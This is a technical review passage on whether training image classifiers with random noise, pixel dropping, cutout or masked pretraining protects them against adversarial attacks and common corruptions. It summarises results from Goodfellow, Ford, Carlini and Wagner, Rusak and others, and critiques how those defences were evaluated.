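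On ImageNet, the gap between training and test accuracy was no larger on noisy images than on clean ones. The network trained with noise of σ up to 0.4 scored 78.3% on noisy training images and 65.2% on noisy test images, compared with 87.7% and 74.2% on clean ones. Training with noise lowered accuracy on clean test images only slightly, from 75.9% to 74.2%.

### Uniform noise from a cube and from a ball

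Sutton and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion. They used CIFAR-10 and the same kind of small two-class network as in their attack experiments. They compared uniform noise, which fills a cube because its limit a applies to each value, with noise drawn evenly from a ball, where the limit applies to the ℓ2 length. They set the ball's radius to 32a, which gave both kinds of noise the same typical length.

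In 3,072 dimensions, a single coordinate of a random point in a ball is almost normally distributed, so the experiment comes close to comparing uniform and Gaussian noise at equal variance. The table gives averages for test images over the nine pairs of consecutively numbered classes.

| Noise in training | Equivalent σ | Accuracy | Correct images flipped by the attack | Average ℓ2 length of successful attacks |
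|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| Cube, a = 0.1 | 0.06 | 92.3% | 94.2% | 0.51 |
| Ball, radius 3.2 | 0.06 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 0.51 |
| Cube, a = 0.5 | 0.29 | 88.6% | 93.3% | 0.82 |
| Ball, radius 16 | 0.29 | 88.1% | 93.0% | 0.87 |
| Cube, a = 1 | 0.58 | 84.1% | 90.2% | 1.01 |
| Ball, radius 32 | 0.58 | 84.7% | 90.7% | 0.99 |

The shape of the noise made little difference, as the theory predicts. Strong noise lowered accuracy by about nine points on average, and with a = 1 the accuracy for ships and trucks fell from 95.8% to 74.6%. Sutton and colleagues concluded that even large noise in training doesn't significantly reduce susceptibility to attack.

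Training with mild noise seems to have made the networks easier to attack, because the successful perturbations were only about half as long as those for networks trained without noise. This may be an artefact of the attack's single-gradient search, which can overestimate the distance to the boundary. Noise training smooths the loss, so the gradient may point more directly at the boundary. The networks trained without noise could have had equally close boundaries that the search missed. An attack with many steps could test this explanation.

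Successful perturbations were slightly longer on average after training with the strongest noise than after training without noise, but Sutton and colleagues warn that this may not be a real gain. Images near the boundary are the easiest to attack, and a less accurate network is more likely to misclassify them before any attack, which removes them from the average. Counting all test images avoids this bias. Without noise training, 9.4% of them were classified correctly at first and kept their class at every perturbation length tried, compared with between 4.2% and 7.8% with noise training.

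Some of the lost accuracy probably comes from the training recipe. Every training image carried noise drawn from the same wide range, so at a = 1 the networks were never trained on nearly clean images. They classified only 87% of clean training images correctly. Ford and colleagues included weak noise in training, and their ImageNet network lost only 1.7 points of accuracy on clean test images. A larger image also gives the network more pixels over which to average the noise.

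### Why the verdicts differ

By the half-space formula, a classifier with a flat boundary withstands every perturbation of ℓ2 length ε if its error rate in Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is below Φ(−ε/σ). The larger ε/σ is in a test, the lower the error rate that noise training must achieve.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) reports the most favourable result, from a test in which the attack was small relative to the training noise. A classifier trained on noise with σ = 0.08 kept an accuracy of 92.84% under attacks limited to a length of 0.15, compared with 12.86% without noise training. The paper's explanation is that this noise has a typical length of 4.8, so a perturbation of length 0.15 lies well within the region that training covers. But length alone can't explain the result, because a perturbation's direction also matters.

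The ratio of the attack limit to σ explains this better. A limit of 0.15 is only 1.9 times σ, so a flat boundary lies beyond the limit if the classifier errs on fewer than 3% of noisy copies, which noise training can achieve. With a limit of 0.5, the error rate would have to be below about two in ten billion. Even at 0.15, PGD damaged the noise-trained classifier much more than Gaussian noise of the same size did.

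Goodfellow and colleagues' test was far more demanding. FGSM with ε = 0.25 moves a digit by 7.0, about 48 times the standard deviation of uniform noise with the same limit (0.144). A flat boundary 7.0 away would give an error rate below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ under this noise. No amount of noise training could produce an error rate that low, and a network can pass such a test only if its boundary is far from flat.

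Noise training mainly affects boundaries that the noise sometimes crosses. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on each image 200 times, with new noise each time. A flat boundary that noise crosses once in 200 draws is 2.6σ from the image, and a boundary much farther away rarely causes an error the network could learn from. Training can still affect these farther boundaries, because the loss rises before a noisy copy reaches the boundary, and learning from one image also affects others. A larger σ lets the noise reach farther boundaries but hides more of the image.

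Uniform noise probably has a worse reputation because of these differences between tests. Goodfellow and colleagues used a very large limit, and Sutton and colleagues used a fixed noise range. Neither experiment suggests that Gaussian noise of the same variance would have done much better.

### A defence built on Gaussian noise

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a defence that combines noise training with a bounded activation function. The function returns its input unchanged if it is between 0 and a ceiling t, 0 if it is lower, and t if it is higher. The ceiling was meant to stop a small perturbation from growing as it passes through the layers. The defence added almost no overhead to training. They claimed that it worked against many kinds of attack, and that attackers would need perturbations large enough to see.

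Their argument for the ceiling is weak. They showed that a bounded network's output can't change by more than a fixed amount, however large the perturbation, but this follows from the output having a limited range. A small perturbation could still move the output across that whole range, and a much smaller change in output is often enough to alter the predicted class.

They preferred noise to adversarial training because noise covers many directions, while adversarial training usually strengthens the model in only one direction per input. They also preferred Gaussian noise to uniform noise, reasoning that Gaussian noise teaches the model to lower its confidence gradually as the input moves away from a training example.

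A case with only two training images, one from each class, shows how gradual this decline is. Suppose they are a distance D apart. For a classifier that fits the noisy copies perfectly, the logarithm of the odds between the classes at a distance t along the line from the first image to the second is

(D² − 2Dt)/(2σ²)

The decline is smooth, but with D = 10 and σ = 0.05, the noise level for CIFAR-10, the probability of the first class falls from 99% to 1% over a distance of 0.0023 around the midpoint between the images. Everywhere else on the line, the classifier gives one of the two classes a probability above 99%.

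Four months later, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, broke the defence with an existing attack. The attack picks a wrong class c and searches for the image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + k·max(highest score of any other class − score of c, 0)

The first term keeps the perturbation short. The second is zero once c has the highest score, and a search over k balances the two. Carlini and Wagner couldn't obtain the original code, so they rebuilt the defence from its description, with σ = 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10. They attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, choosing the wrong class at random. Every attack succeeded, with these average ℓ2 lengths:

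| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Bounded activation only | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian noise only | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Both | 2.58 | 0.67 |

Noise training alone made the perturbation needed to fool the network 30% longer on MNIST and 18% longer on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training lengthens it considerably more, according to Carlini and Wagner. They found the perturbations for the noise-trained network no easier to see than those for an undefended one. Adding the ceiling to noise training brought no useful benefit.

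The small gain on CIFAR-10 is unsurprising at such a low noise level. If the boundary with the chosen class were flat and 0.56 away, noise with σ = 0.05 would push an image across it in about one draw out of 10²⁹. An image's nearest boundary is usually closer than its boundary with a random class, but for most images the noise would still cause no errors during training.

*A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) lists the defence among those that fail against strong attacks with full access to the model. Gaussian noise nevertheless remained a standard option in defence software. The manual *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) includes it among the defences and calls its independence from the attack strategy an important advantage, although this independence is also its main weakness.

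### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a defence look strong by making gradients useless to the attack, while the nearby errors remain. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of eight levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM has no direction to follow. An attacker can get around this by computing gradients as if the rounding step were absent, or by crafting the image against another model.

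In principle, training with weak noise could also encourage gradient masking, because a model can lower the noise penalty by becoming more confident. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies its weights and constant by 10, so that a score of 2 becomes 20. The boundary doesn't move, but the small-noise penalty falls by a factor of about 500,000. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the correct class then rounds to 1, and the computed gradient of the loss can be exactly zero. FGSM fails when that happens, although the gradient of the score is still usable. Carlini and Wagner's attack works on the scores, so high confidence doesn't stop it.

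In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed "logit squeezing", another defence that uses Gaussian noise. It trains on noisy images and penalises large class scores. The resulting networks seemed to withstand PGD, although they were not trained on attacks. Later that year, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues showed in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that the method mainly made adversarial images harder for PGD to find. With more steps and many random starting points, PGD found them.

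Ford and colleagues proposed accuracy in random noise as a check for gradient masking, because measuring it requires no gradients. If a defence moves a roughly flat decision boundary farther from the inputs, accuracy in noise should rise too. They tested several published ImageNet defences that earlier work had shown to rely on masked gradients, including JPEG compression, fewer brightness levels, and random resizing and padding. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

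The check can't detect a weak defence that trains on noise, because such training directly raises accuracy on noisy inputs. The 2017 defence would probably have passed. The check can also wrongly flag a defence as weak, as it would for Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which is robust to small crafted perturbations but not to noise.

Images crafted against another model provide a second check. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the digits crafted against the ordinary network. If adversarial training had only masked the network's gradients, this error rate should have been far higher. The error rate was slightly lower, at 17.9%, on digits crafted against the adversarially trained network itself, which suggests that a single gradient step wasn't finding the worst perturbations.

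### Structured noise and newer models

In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) matched Gaussian noise to the changes an attack causes inside a network. They attacked a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST and recorded how the outputs of one hidden layer changed. From these changes they computed a covariance matrix, which describes how strongly each unit varies and which units vary together. They drew noise with the same covariance, so that it was strongest in the directions the attack disturbed most. They then froze the network up to that layer and retrained the later layers on clean images, with the noise added to the hidden layer.

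They compared this structured noise with two simpler kinds of the same total variance. Independent noise kept the differences in strength between units but not the correlations, and plain noise had the same strength in every unit. The table shows accuracy at ε = 0.16 with noise in the second layer, averaged over ten runs. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, and the Square attack uses only the model's output scores.

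| Attack | Structured noise | Independent noise | Plain noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| AutoPGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Square | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

Correlations between units helped here, but not in every layer. With noise in the first layer and AutoPGD at ε = 0.10, accuracy was 56% with independent noise, 50% with plain noise and 49% with structured noise.

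Ordinary Gaussian noise on the input, with σ = 0.45, generally protected better than structured noise against weak and moderate attacks, but worse against strong ones. Combining structured noise with input noise of σ = 0.25 worked better than either alone, particularly against strong attacks. Adversarial training outperformed structured noise, with 74% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1 compared with 57%.

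The method can find a useful covariance without an attack. Preble and colleagues also computed one from the changes that Gaussian noise on the images caused in the hidden layer. Under AutoPGD at ε = 0.04, this version reached 69%, compared with 72% for the covariance computed from AutoPGD. At ε = 0.18, it did better, reaching 33% compared with 25%. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from how the early layers reshape any small disturbance.

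These accuracies may be too high. The noise stayed on during testing, whether it was added to the hidden layer or to the input, so the results don't separate the effect of noise training from that of random predictions. An adaptive attack would average its gradients over many noise draws, and Preble and colleagues don't describe doing this. Stronger noise also significantly reduced accuracy on clean images.

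There is less evidence about vision transformers. Preble and colleagues fine-tuned a small one on CIFAR-10 to an accuracy above 98%, and attacks with ε = 4/255 and 8/255 reduced that to a few percent. Adding structured noise after the first block improved robustness in some settings, and stronger attacks required stronger noise. They didn't compare this method with adversarial training. Because the noise was in a hidden layer, the experiment also doesn't show how much protection a transformer gains from training on noisy images.

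For models that combine images and text, *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* proposes fine-tuning on noisy images so that the model refuses harmful requests more reliably. To counter stronger, optimised perturbations, the method adds a diffusion model that first makes the perturbation more like Gaussian noise. Results for the combined system therefore can't show how much protection comes from noise training alone.

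## Does training with randomly zeroed inputs protect against crafted attacks?

Whether training with randomly zeroed inputs protects a classifier probably depends on how the attack spreads its changes across the input. A sparse attack changes a few input values by a large amount, while a dense attack such as FGSM changes every value slightly. Training with random zeroing teaches the classifier to cope with the loss of individual values, and that loss resembles a sparse attack much more than a dense one.

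Robustness to a few overwritten inputs can conflict with robustness to FGSM. In the earlier example of one strong input and 100 weak ones, the zeroing penalty favours the classifier that uses the weak inputs. An attacker who can overwrite inputs with anything from −1 to 1 has to change 17 of them to flip that classifier, but only one to flip the classifier that uses the strong input. But FGSM fools the weak-input classifier more easily.

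The related methods cutout and random erasing blank out a whole block of the image, so they might help against an attacker who covers one region, for instance with a sticker. Dropout zeroes randomly chosen hidden units during training, rather than inputs. This prepares a network for the loss of a few hidden units, but an attacker who can only change the image can't switch units off one by one, and a small dense perturbation shifts many of them at once.

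### Dropping single values

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) used random zeroing as a defence in *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs with randomly zeroed values, and kept zeroing values at test time. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so zero meant mid-grey.

The networks could classify most images from a small fraction of their input values. A 110-layer network trained with 90% of the values dropped classified 81.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly at that same drop rate, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary network on complete images. Drawing a new drop rate between 0 and 100% for each training image raised accuracy from 81.1% to 83.0%. On traffic signs, dropping 90% of the values lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points.

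The attack was PGD, with the gradient averaged over ten copies of the image, each with inputs randomly dropped. On CIFAR-10, it could change 3% of the pixels, move the image by an ℓ2 length of 1, or change each value by up to 16/255. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the last two limits are 0.5 and 8/255. Hosseini and colleagues reported the results only in plots, which show higher robustness at higher drop rates under all three limits. Against the attack limited to 3% of the pixels, they also averaged predictions over ten copies and rejected images with uncertain predictions. At high drop rates, accuracy under attack was then about the same as on clean images.

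Much of this protection seems to come from dropping inputs at test time. The sparse-attack experiments used the same trained network at every drop rate, so the differences between rates can't come from training.

Dropping inputs does not reliably remove all of the attack's changes either. An attack on 3% of a CIFAR-10 image changes about 92 values, and about nine of them survive on average when the defence drops 90% of the inputs. The chance that none survive is about one in 16,000. In a linear classifier with b = 0, dropping shrinks the clean score and the effect of the attack by the same factor on average, so it gives no advantage. The benefit must come from what the network has learned, from the rejection rule, or from the difficulty of attacking a random target.

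At a drop rate of 90%, about 35% of the input values are zeroed in all ten copies, so the attack gets no gradient for them in that step. At a drop rate of 99%, this happens to about 90% of the values. The attack is therefore weakest at the high drop rates that make the defence look most effective. Averaging the gradient over hundreds of copies instead of ten would be a fairer test.

Training at a 90% drop rate produced first-layer filters with nearly all their weight on the central pixel, similar to those in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. Hosseini and colleagues saw this as another sign of robustness, but the resemblance is weak evidence because a filter that combines neighbouring pixels is of little use anyway when nine in ten of their values are missing.

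*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) describes a related defence that keeps only a small, fixed number of pixels in each copy of an image and takes a majority vote over many copies. A copy with few pixels often contains none of the altered ones, which also makes a guarantee possible. Each grey value s enters the network as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a missing pixel as (0, 0), so the network can tell a missing pixel from a black one. In attacks on MNIST, the median digit withstood changes to as many as 31 pixels, compared with 22 for the best earlier defence, but the method lowered accuracy by about 2.3%. This is good evidence that zeroing helps against sparse attacks, though the zeroing was again combined with voting at test time.

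### Training against the worst deletions

The crafted counterpart of random zeroing is older than FGSM. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained linear classifiers to withstand the deletion of whichever K inputs hurt most. With labels y = ±1, the classifier minimises

½‖w‖₂² + C · Σ max over S of [1 − y(w·x − Σ_{j∈S} wⱼxⱼ)]₊

The outer sum runs over the training examples, S is any set of K inputs, and [t]₊ is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. C sets the balance between small weights and a small loss. Without the deletions, this is the objective of a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier that penalises every example scoring less than 1 on the correct side.

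Each input contributes y·wⱼxⱼ separately, so the worst choice of K inputs to zero is the K with the largest contributions. The maximum can therefore be found without searching through the huge number of ways to choose, for example, 25 pixels from 784. The whole problem is convex, but the number of variables it requires is proportional to the number of examples times the number of inputs.

In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, randomly zeroing 10% of them almost never lowers the score below 1, so the SVM loss stays near zero and training barely changes the classifier. But with K = 21, the worst deletion flips the prediction and the loss is 1.1.

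Globerson and Roweis compared their method with an ordinary SVM on 12 pairs of MNIST digits that are hard to tell apart, with 50 training images per digit. They deleted up to 150 random pixels from each test image and chose K on separate images with the same number of deletions. Their classifier lost less accuracy than the SVM as the number of deletions grew. For fours and sevens with 50 deletions, K = 25 worked best. On a public collection of spam and legitimate email, their method did better than the SVM even when no words were deleted. On one author's email, it was better up to about 20 deletions, after which both classifiers did no better than always guessing the more common class.

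These tests show that training against the worst deletions helps against random ones, which is the reverse of the question here. Globerson and Roweis didn't include a classifier trained on random deletions, or measure accuracy when an adversary chooses the deletions at test time. Deletion is also a limited attack. On digits with a black background encoded as 0, it can only erase ink, while a general sparse attack can also add it.

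More recent work applies the same idea to deep networks and attacks that can overwrite pixels. For example, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) studies adversarial training aimed specifically at sparse attacks.

### Cutout, random erasing and dropout

Erasing a block is better for clean accuracy than scattering noise over a similar number of pixels. In *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017), erasing lowered a CIFAR-10 network's error rate from 5.17% to 4.31%, while random noise raised it to 6.52%. Random erasing also slowed the loss of accuracy when part of the image was covered, but covering part of an image at random is not a crafted attack.

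Most measurements of cutout under PGD come from networks that also had adversarial training, and they disagree:

- In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), adding cutout to random cropping improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD with ε = 8/255.
- *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) found that cutout performed poorly compared with methods that mix two images. Under 20-step PGD with the same ε, robust accuracy was 36.5% when cutout came before the training attack and 27.6% when it came after.
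- *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) added cutout to training on one-step attacks and gained about 1.5 points under ten-step PGD, reaching 48.3%. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, the figure was 43.8%.
- *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) found that random erasing raised robust accuracy. It also reduced robust overfitting, the tendency of robust accuracy on test images to fall late in adversarial training.

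The order of operations may explain the nine-point gap in the 2022 results. If cutout comes second, it erases part of the crafted perturbation, so the network trains against a weaker attack. Under Gaussian noise the ranking was reversed, with 66.0% accuracy when cutout came first and 68.1% when it came second.

A gain of a point or two on top of adversarial training is weak evidence that cutout protects a network by itself. *You Only Need Half* (2024) tested CIFAR-10 networks under PGD after training with eight kinds of augmentation, including cutout and random erasing. Its main finding is that adding another method, which uses only part of each image's content, improved robust accuracy by an average of 4.17%, a gain due to that method rather than to cutout or random erasing.

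The evidence on dropout is older but clearer. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that dropout, like pretraining and averaging several models, doesn't significantly reduce vulnerability to crafted perturbations. They trained maxout networks with dropout, and networks of this kind misclassified most digits perturbed with FGSM. *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (2018) nevertheless proposed a form of dropout as a defence.

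### Masked pretraining

Random zeroing now has its largest role in pretraining. A masked autoencoder (MAE), which descends from the denoising autoencoder, divides an image into 196 patches, hides a random 75% of them and learns to reconstruct those from the remaining 49. The part of the network that processes the visible patches is then trained as a classifier on complete, labelled images.

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*, attacked five ImageNet classifiers with the same vision-transformer architecture but different pretraining. MoCo v3 learns by comparing images rather than reconstructing them. BEiT and PeCo predict a code summarising the content of each hidden patch, while MAE predicts the patch's raw pixels. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy under attacks with an ℓ∞ limit.

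| Training | Clean images | PGD, ε = 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.5/255 | PGD, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 81.8% | 26.2% | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| MoCo v3 | 83.1% | 32.1% | 7.8% | 11.9% |
| BEiT | 83.2% | 25.0% | 4.5% | 6.9% |
| PeCo | 84.5% | 31.2% | 3.9% | 13.1% |
| MAE | 83.6% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

MAE was by far the easiest to attack, even though its training hid three quarters of each image. None of the masked methods beat ordinary training under AutoAttack, which reduced every model's accuracy to 0.4% or less at ε = 1/255.

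Huang and colleagues attribute MAE's vulnerability to its reconstruction target. To predict raw pixels, a network has to learn fine texture, and crafted perturbations mostly consist of fine detail. When they removed the fine detail from clean images, MAE lost more accuracy than the other models, which supports their explanation. The explanation is plausible, but MAE is the only model in the table that predicts raw pixels, so something else about its training could be responsible.

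A more recent test seems to contradict this. In *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026) describe a fine-tuned MAE as quite robust. On ten ImageNet classes, the strongest blur lowered its accuracy only from about 90% to 81%. They also ranked each image's patches by how much the network attended to them and masked the highest-ranked ones. Accuracy stayed high with half the patches masked and was 60.8% with 90% masked.

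The two results are compatible. Shrivastava and colleagues measured how well MAE copes with damage, but they didn't test whether it copes better than other models or use a gradient-based attack. Masking the most-attended patches uses the model to choose the damage, so it is closer to worst-case deletion than to random zeroing. But attention is only a rough guide to which patches matter, and an attacker who used the loss to choose them could probably do more harm. So MAE tolerates missing patches, as its pretraining would suggest, but remains vulnerable to small dense changes.

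Theory also gives little reason to expect more. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation*, constructed a case in which an autoencoder reconstructs clean images perfectly and attacked images almost perfectly, yet the small remaining error is enough to make a classifier that receives its output easy to fool. Their defence therefore trains the autoencoder against attacks on its internal representation. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, likewise put attacks into masked pretraining, training the network to reconstruct clean images from attacked patches. They report higher robust accuracy after adversarial training, but note that the benefits of pretraining without attacks are inconsistent. Pretraining with SimMIM, another masked method that predicts raw pixels, gave about the same result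 as no pretraining.

Other recent comparisons mostly concern models that don't reconstruct images. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that robustness varied widely among such models, and that MoCo v3 was the most robust of those using a ResNet. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) cites evidence that DINO, which also doesn't reconstruct images, is more robust than ordinarily trained models to image corruptions but not to crafted attacks. The 2023 table is still the most direct evidence on masked pretraining.

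### The missing comparison with Gaussian and uniform noise

None of these experiments compares training on random zeroing with training on Gaussian and uniform noise of the same size under the same attacks. Hosseini and colleagues did not test additive noise as a control, and Goodfellow and colleagues' noise controls did not include zeroing.

CIFAR-10 values typically lie about 0.25 from mid-grey on a scale from 0 to 1, so replacing 90% of them with mid-grey changes an image by about the same ℓ2 length as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.24, or uniform noise with a = 0.41, before clipping. Even when matched in size, the three corruptions would not be equally hard to classify. The best pixel-dropping network classified 83.0% of images correctly at that drop rate, while Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network classified 62.2% correctly at σ = 0.25. The architectures differ, but zeroing also leaves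 the surviving values exact, whereas additive noise changes every value. A fair experiment would therefore also match the corruptions by accuracy on corrupted images, then test each network on complete images with sparse and dense attacks, so that random predictions couldn't account for the result.

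## Does training on one noise carry over to other corruptions?

Training on moderate Gaussian noise makes an image classifier more accurate under most other kinds of corruption, including some blurs and compression. It barely improves accuracy under fog or low contrast, and on small images it can make accuracy under both much worse.

### The common-corruption benchmarks

The standard tests come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 types of damage to ImageNet's validation images, each at five severities:

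- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise (from the random arrival of light) and impulse noise (a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise).
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

CIFAR-10-C is the CIFAR-10 equivalent of ImageNet-C. The original score, mean corruption error, adds up a network's error rates over the five severities of each corruption, divides the sum by AlexNet's, and averages the result over the 15 types. AlexNet therefore scores 100%, and ResNet50 scores 76.7%. Hendrycks and Dietterich attributed most of that improvement to ResNet50's higher accuracy on clean images. Most later work reports plain accuracy instead.

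The rules discourage training on the 15 test corruptions but allow others, such as uniform noise. Networks respond almost identically to uniform and Gaussian noise of the same length, so this exception allows training on noise that is nearly equivalent to a test corruption. Results on the 12 corruptions outside the noise group are therefore a better measure of how far noise training carries over.

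### From one noise to another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) ran the first large experiment on this question in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions and compared the networks with people at classifying images into 16 everyday categories, such as dogs, chairs and boats. The networks beat the human observers on the distortions they had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance (6.25%) on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people. Training on uniform noise didn't make networks robust to salt-and-pepper noise either.

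A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise may simply learn to ignore pure black and white pixels, which doesn't help against uniform noise.

Two years later, Rusak and colleagues found the opposite with Gaussian noise. They fine-tuned a ResNet50 that had been trained on clean ImageNet photographs, adding noise of σ = 0.5 to half of the images in each batch. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C, averaged over the five severities.

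| Corruption | Ordinary network | Trained on Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 58% |
| Impulse noise | 24% | 57% |
| Glass blur | 27% | 38% |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 47% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 55% |
| JPEG compression | 53% | 62% |
| Snow | 33% | 35% |
| Contrast | 39% | 39% |
| Fog | 46% | 44% |
| All 12 types outside the noise group | 42.3% | 47.1% |

Accuracy on clean photographs barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. Gaussian training more than doubled accuracy on impulse noise, a close relative of salt-and-pepper noise. This result contradicts the earlier pessimism most directly. Training on speckle noise, which isn't one of the 15 test corruptions, also carried over, raising accuracy to 55% on Gaussian noise and 49% on impulse noise.

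### Why the two experiments disagree

Rusak and colleagues point out that the earlier experiment, by Geirhos and colleagues, used much stronger noise. For salt-and-pepper noise, Geirhos and colleagues drew the share of replaced pixels from eight levels between 0 and 95%, half of them at least 50%. Before adding uniform noise, they converted each image to greyscale and cut its contrast to 30%, which makes the noise 3.3 times as strong relative to the picture. A network that failed on these images may therefore have failed because of the low contrast as well as the noise.

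The share of clean images also differed. In the salt-and-pepper training, about one image in eight was clean, because only the 0% level added no noise. Rusak and colleagues kept half of each batch clean.

The third difference is that Rusak and colleagues started from pretrained networks. They got worse results when they trained from random weights, so the start matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) reports a preliminary experiment in which existing networks were also trained further, on uniform noise, and did not improve on salt-and-pepper noise.

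Even with the same architecture, the gain on ImageNet-C depends on the training recipe. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network from scratch with noise of up to σ = 0.4 on every image, and it gained 3.9 points. Rusak and colleagues trained the same architecture with their own recipe at σ = 0.4, and it gained 7.9 points. Neither team varied the share of clean images and the starting point separately, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

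The best noise level depends on which corruptions the network should withstand. Rusak and colleagues trained with σ drawn from the five levels that ImageNet-C uses, between 0.08 and 0.38, and also with σ fixed at 0.5. Accuracy on Gaussian noise was 67% with the five levels and 58% with the single level. On the 12 corruptions outside the noise group, the single level did better, with 47.1% compared with 45.2%.

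Whether training on noise helps with other corruptions depends on how strong the noise is. On CIFAR-10-C, Ford and colleagues raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 81.2% by training with noise up to σ = 0.1, but training with noise up to σ = 0.4 lowered it to 74.7%. The effect probably also depends on image size, because a larger image gives the network more pixels to average over.

### Training against the most damaging noise

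If the choice of noise matters, a network might gain more from noise designed to exploit its current weaknesses. Rusak and colleagues tested this idea with adversarial noise training, which uses the noise generator from their attack experiments. The goal is to

minimise over θ the maximum, over noise distributions P, of the average of L(θ, x + δ, y) for δ drawn from P

Ordinary noise training keeps P fixed, and adversarial training chooses the worst δ for each image, so adversarial noise training lies between them. The procedure has four steps:

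1. Start with a pretrained classifier and a generator whose output is Gaussian noise.
2. Update the generator to raise the classifier's average loss. The noise is independent between pixels and always has an ℓ2 length of 135, about the same as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 after clipping.
3. Update the classifier on a batch in which 50% of the images are clean, 30% carry noise from the current generator and 20% carry noise from saved earlier generators.
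4. Repeat the second and third steps. About three times per pass through the training data, discard the generator and train a new one from scratch against the current classifier.

The fresh generators matter because a single one can get stuck on a noise the classifier has already learned to handle. The saved ones stop the classifier from forgetting earlier noises. Without the saved generators, accuracy on all of ImageNet-C fell from 51.1% to 48.9%, slightly below the 49.4% for plain Gaussian training.

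The next table shows the median ℓ2 length of noise needed to make each network misclassify an image. For the last column, Rusak and colleagues trained four new generators against each finished network.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.0 | 39.1 | 15.7 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 74.8 | 74.9 | 31.8 |
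| Adversarial noise training | 76.0% | 136.7 | 137.0 | 95.4 |

Adversarial noise training made the network 3.5 times as tolerant of Gaussian noise as the ordinary network, and six times as tolerant of learned noise. Plain Gaussian training only doubled both tolerances. The Gaussian-trained network's median of 74.8 is well below the length of the noise used in training, perhaps because it was trained only on clean images and images at full noise strength.

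Most of this extra tolerance is specific to noise. On the 12 other corruptions, adversarial noise training reached 47.7% accuracy, only 0.6 points more than plain Gaussian training. It also added almost nothing against PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.001, with 28.6% accuracy compared with 28.1%.

Rusak and colleagues also let the generator coordinate the noise within 3-by-3-pixel blocks, so the noise can form small flakes. Accuracy on snow rose from 36% to 39%, but average accuracy over the 12 corruptions fell slightly, to 47.0%.

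### Losses on fog and contrast

Averages hide the main cost of noise training. Ford and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, with these accuracies:

| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
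| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Contrast, most severe level only | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |

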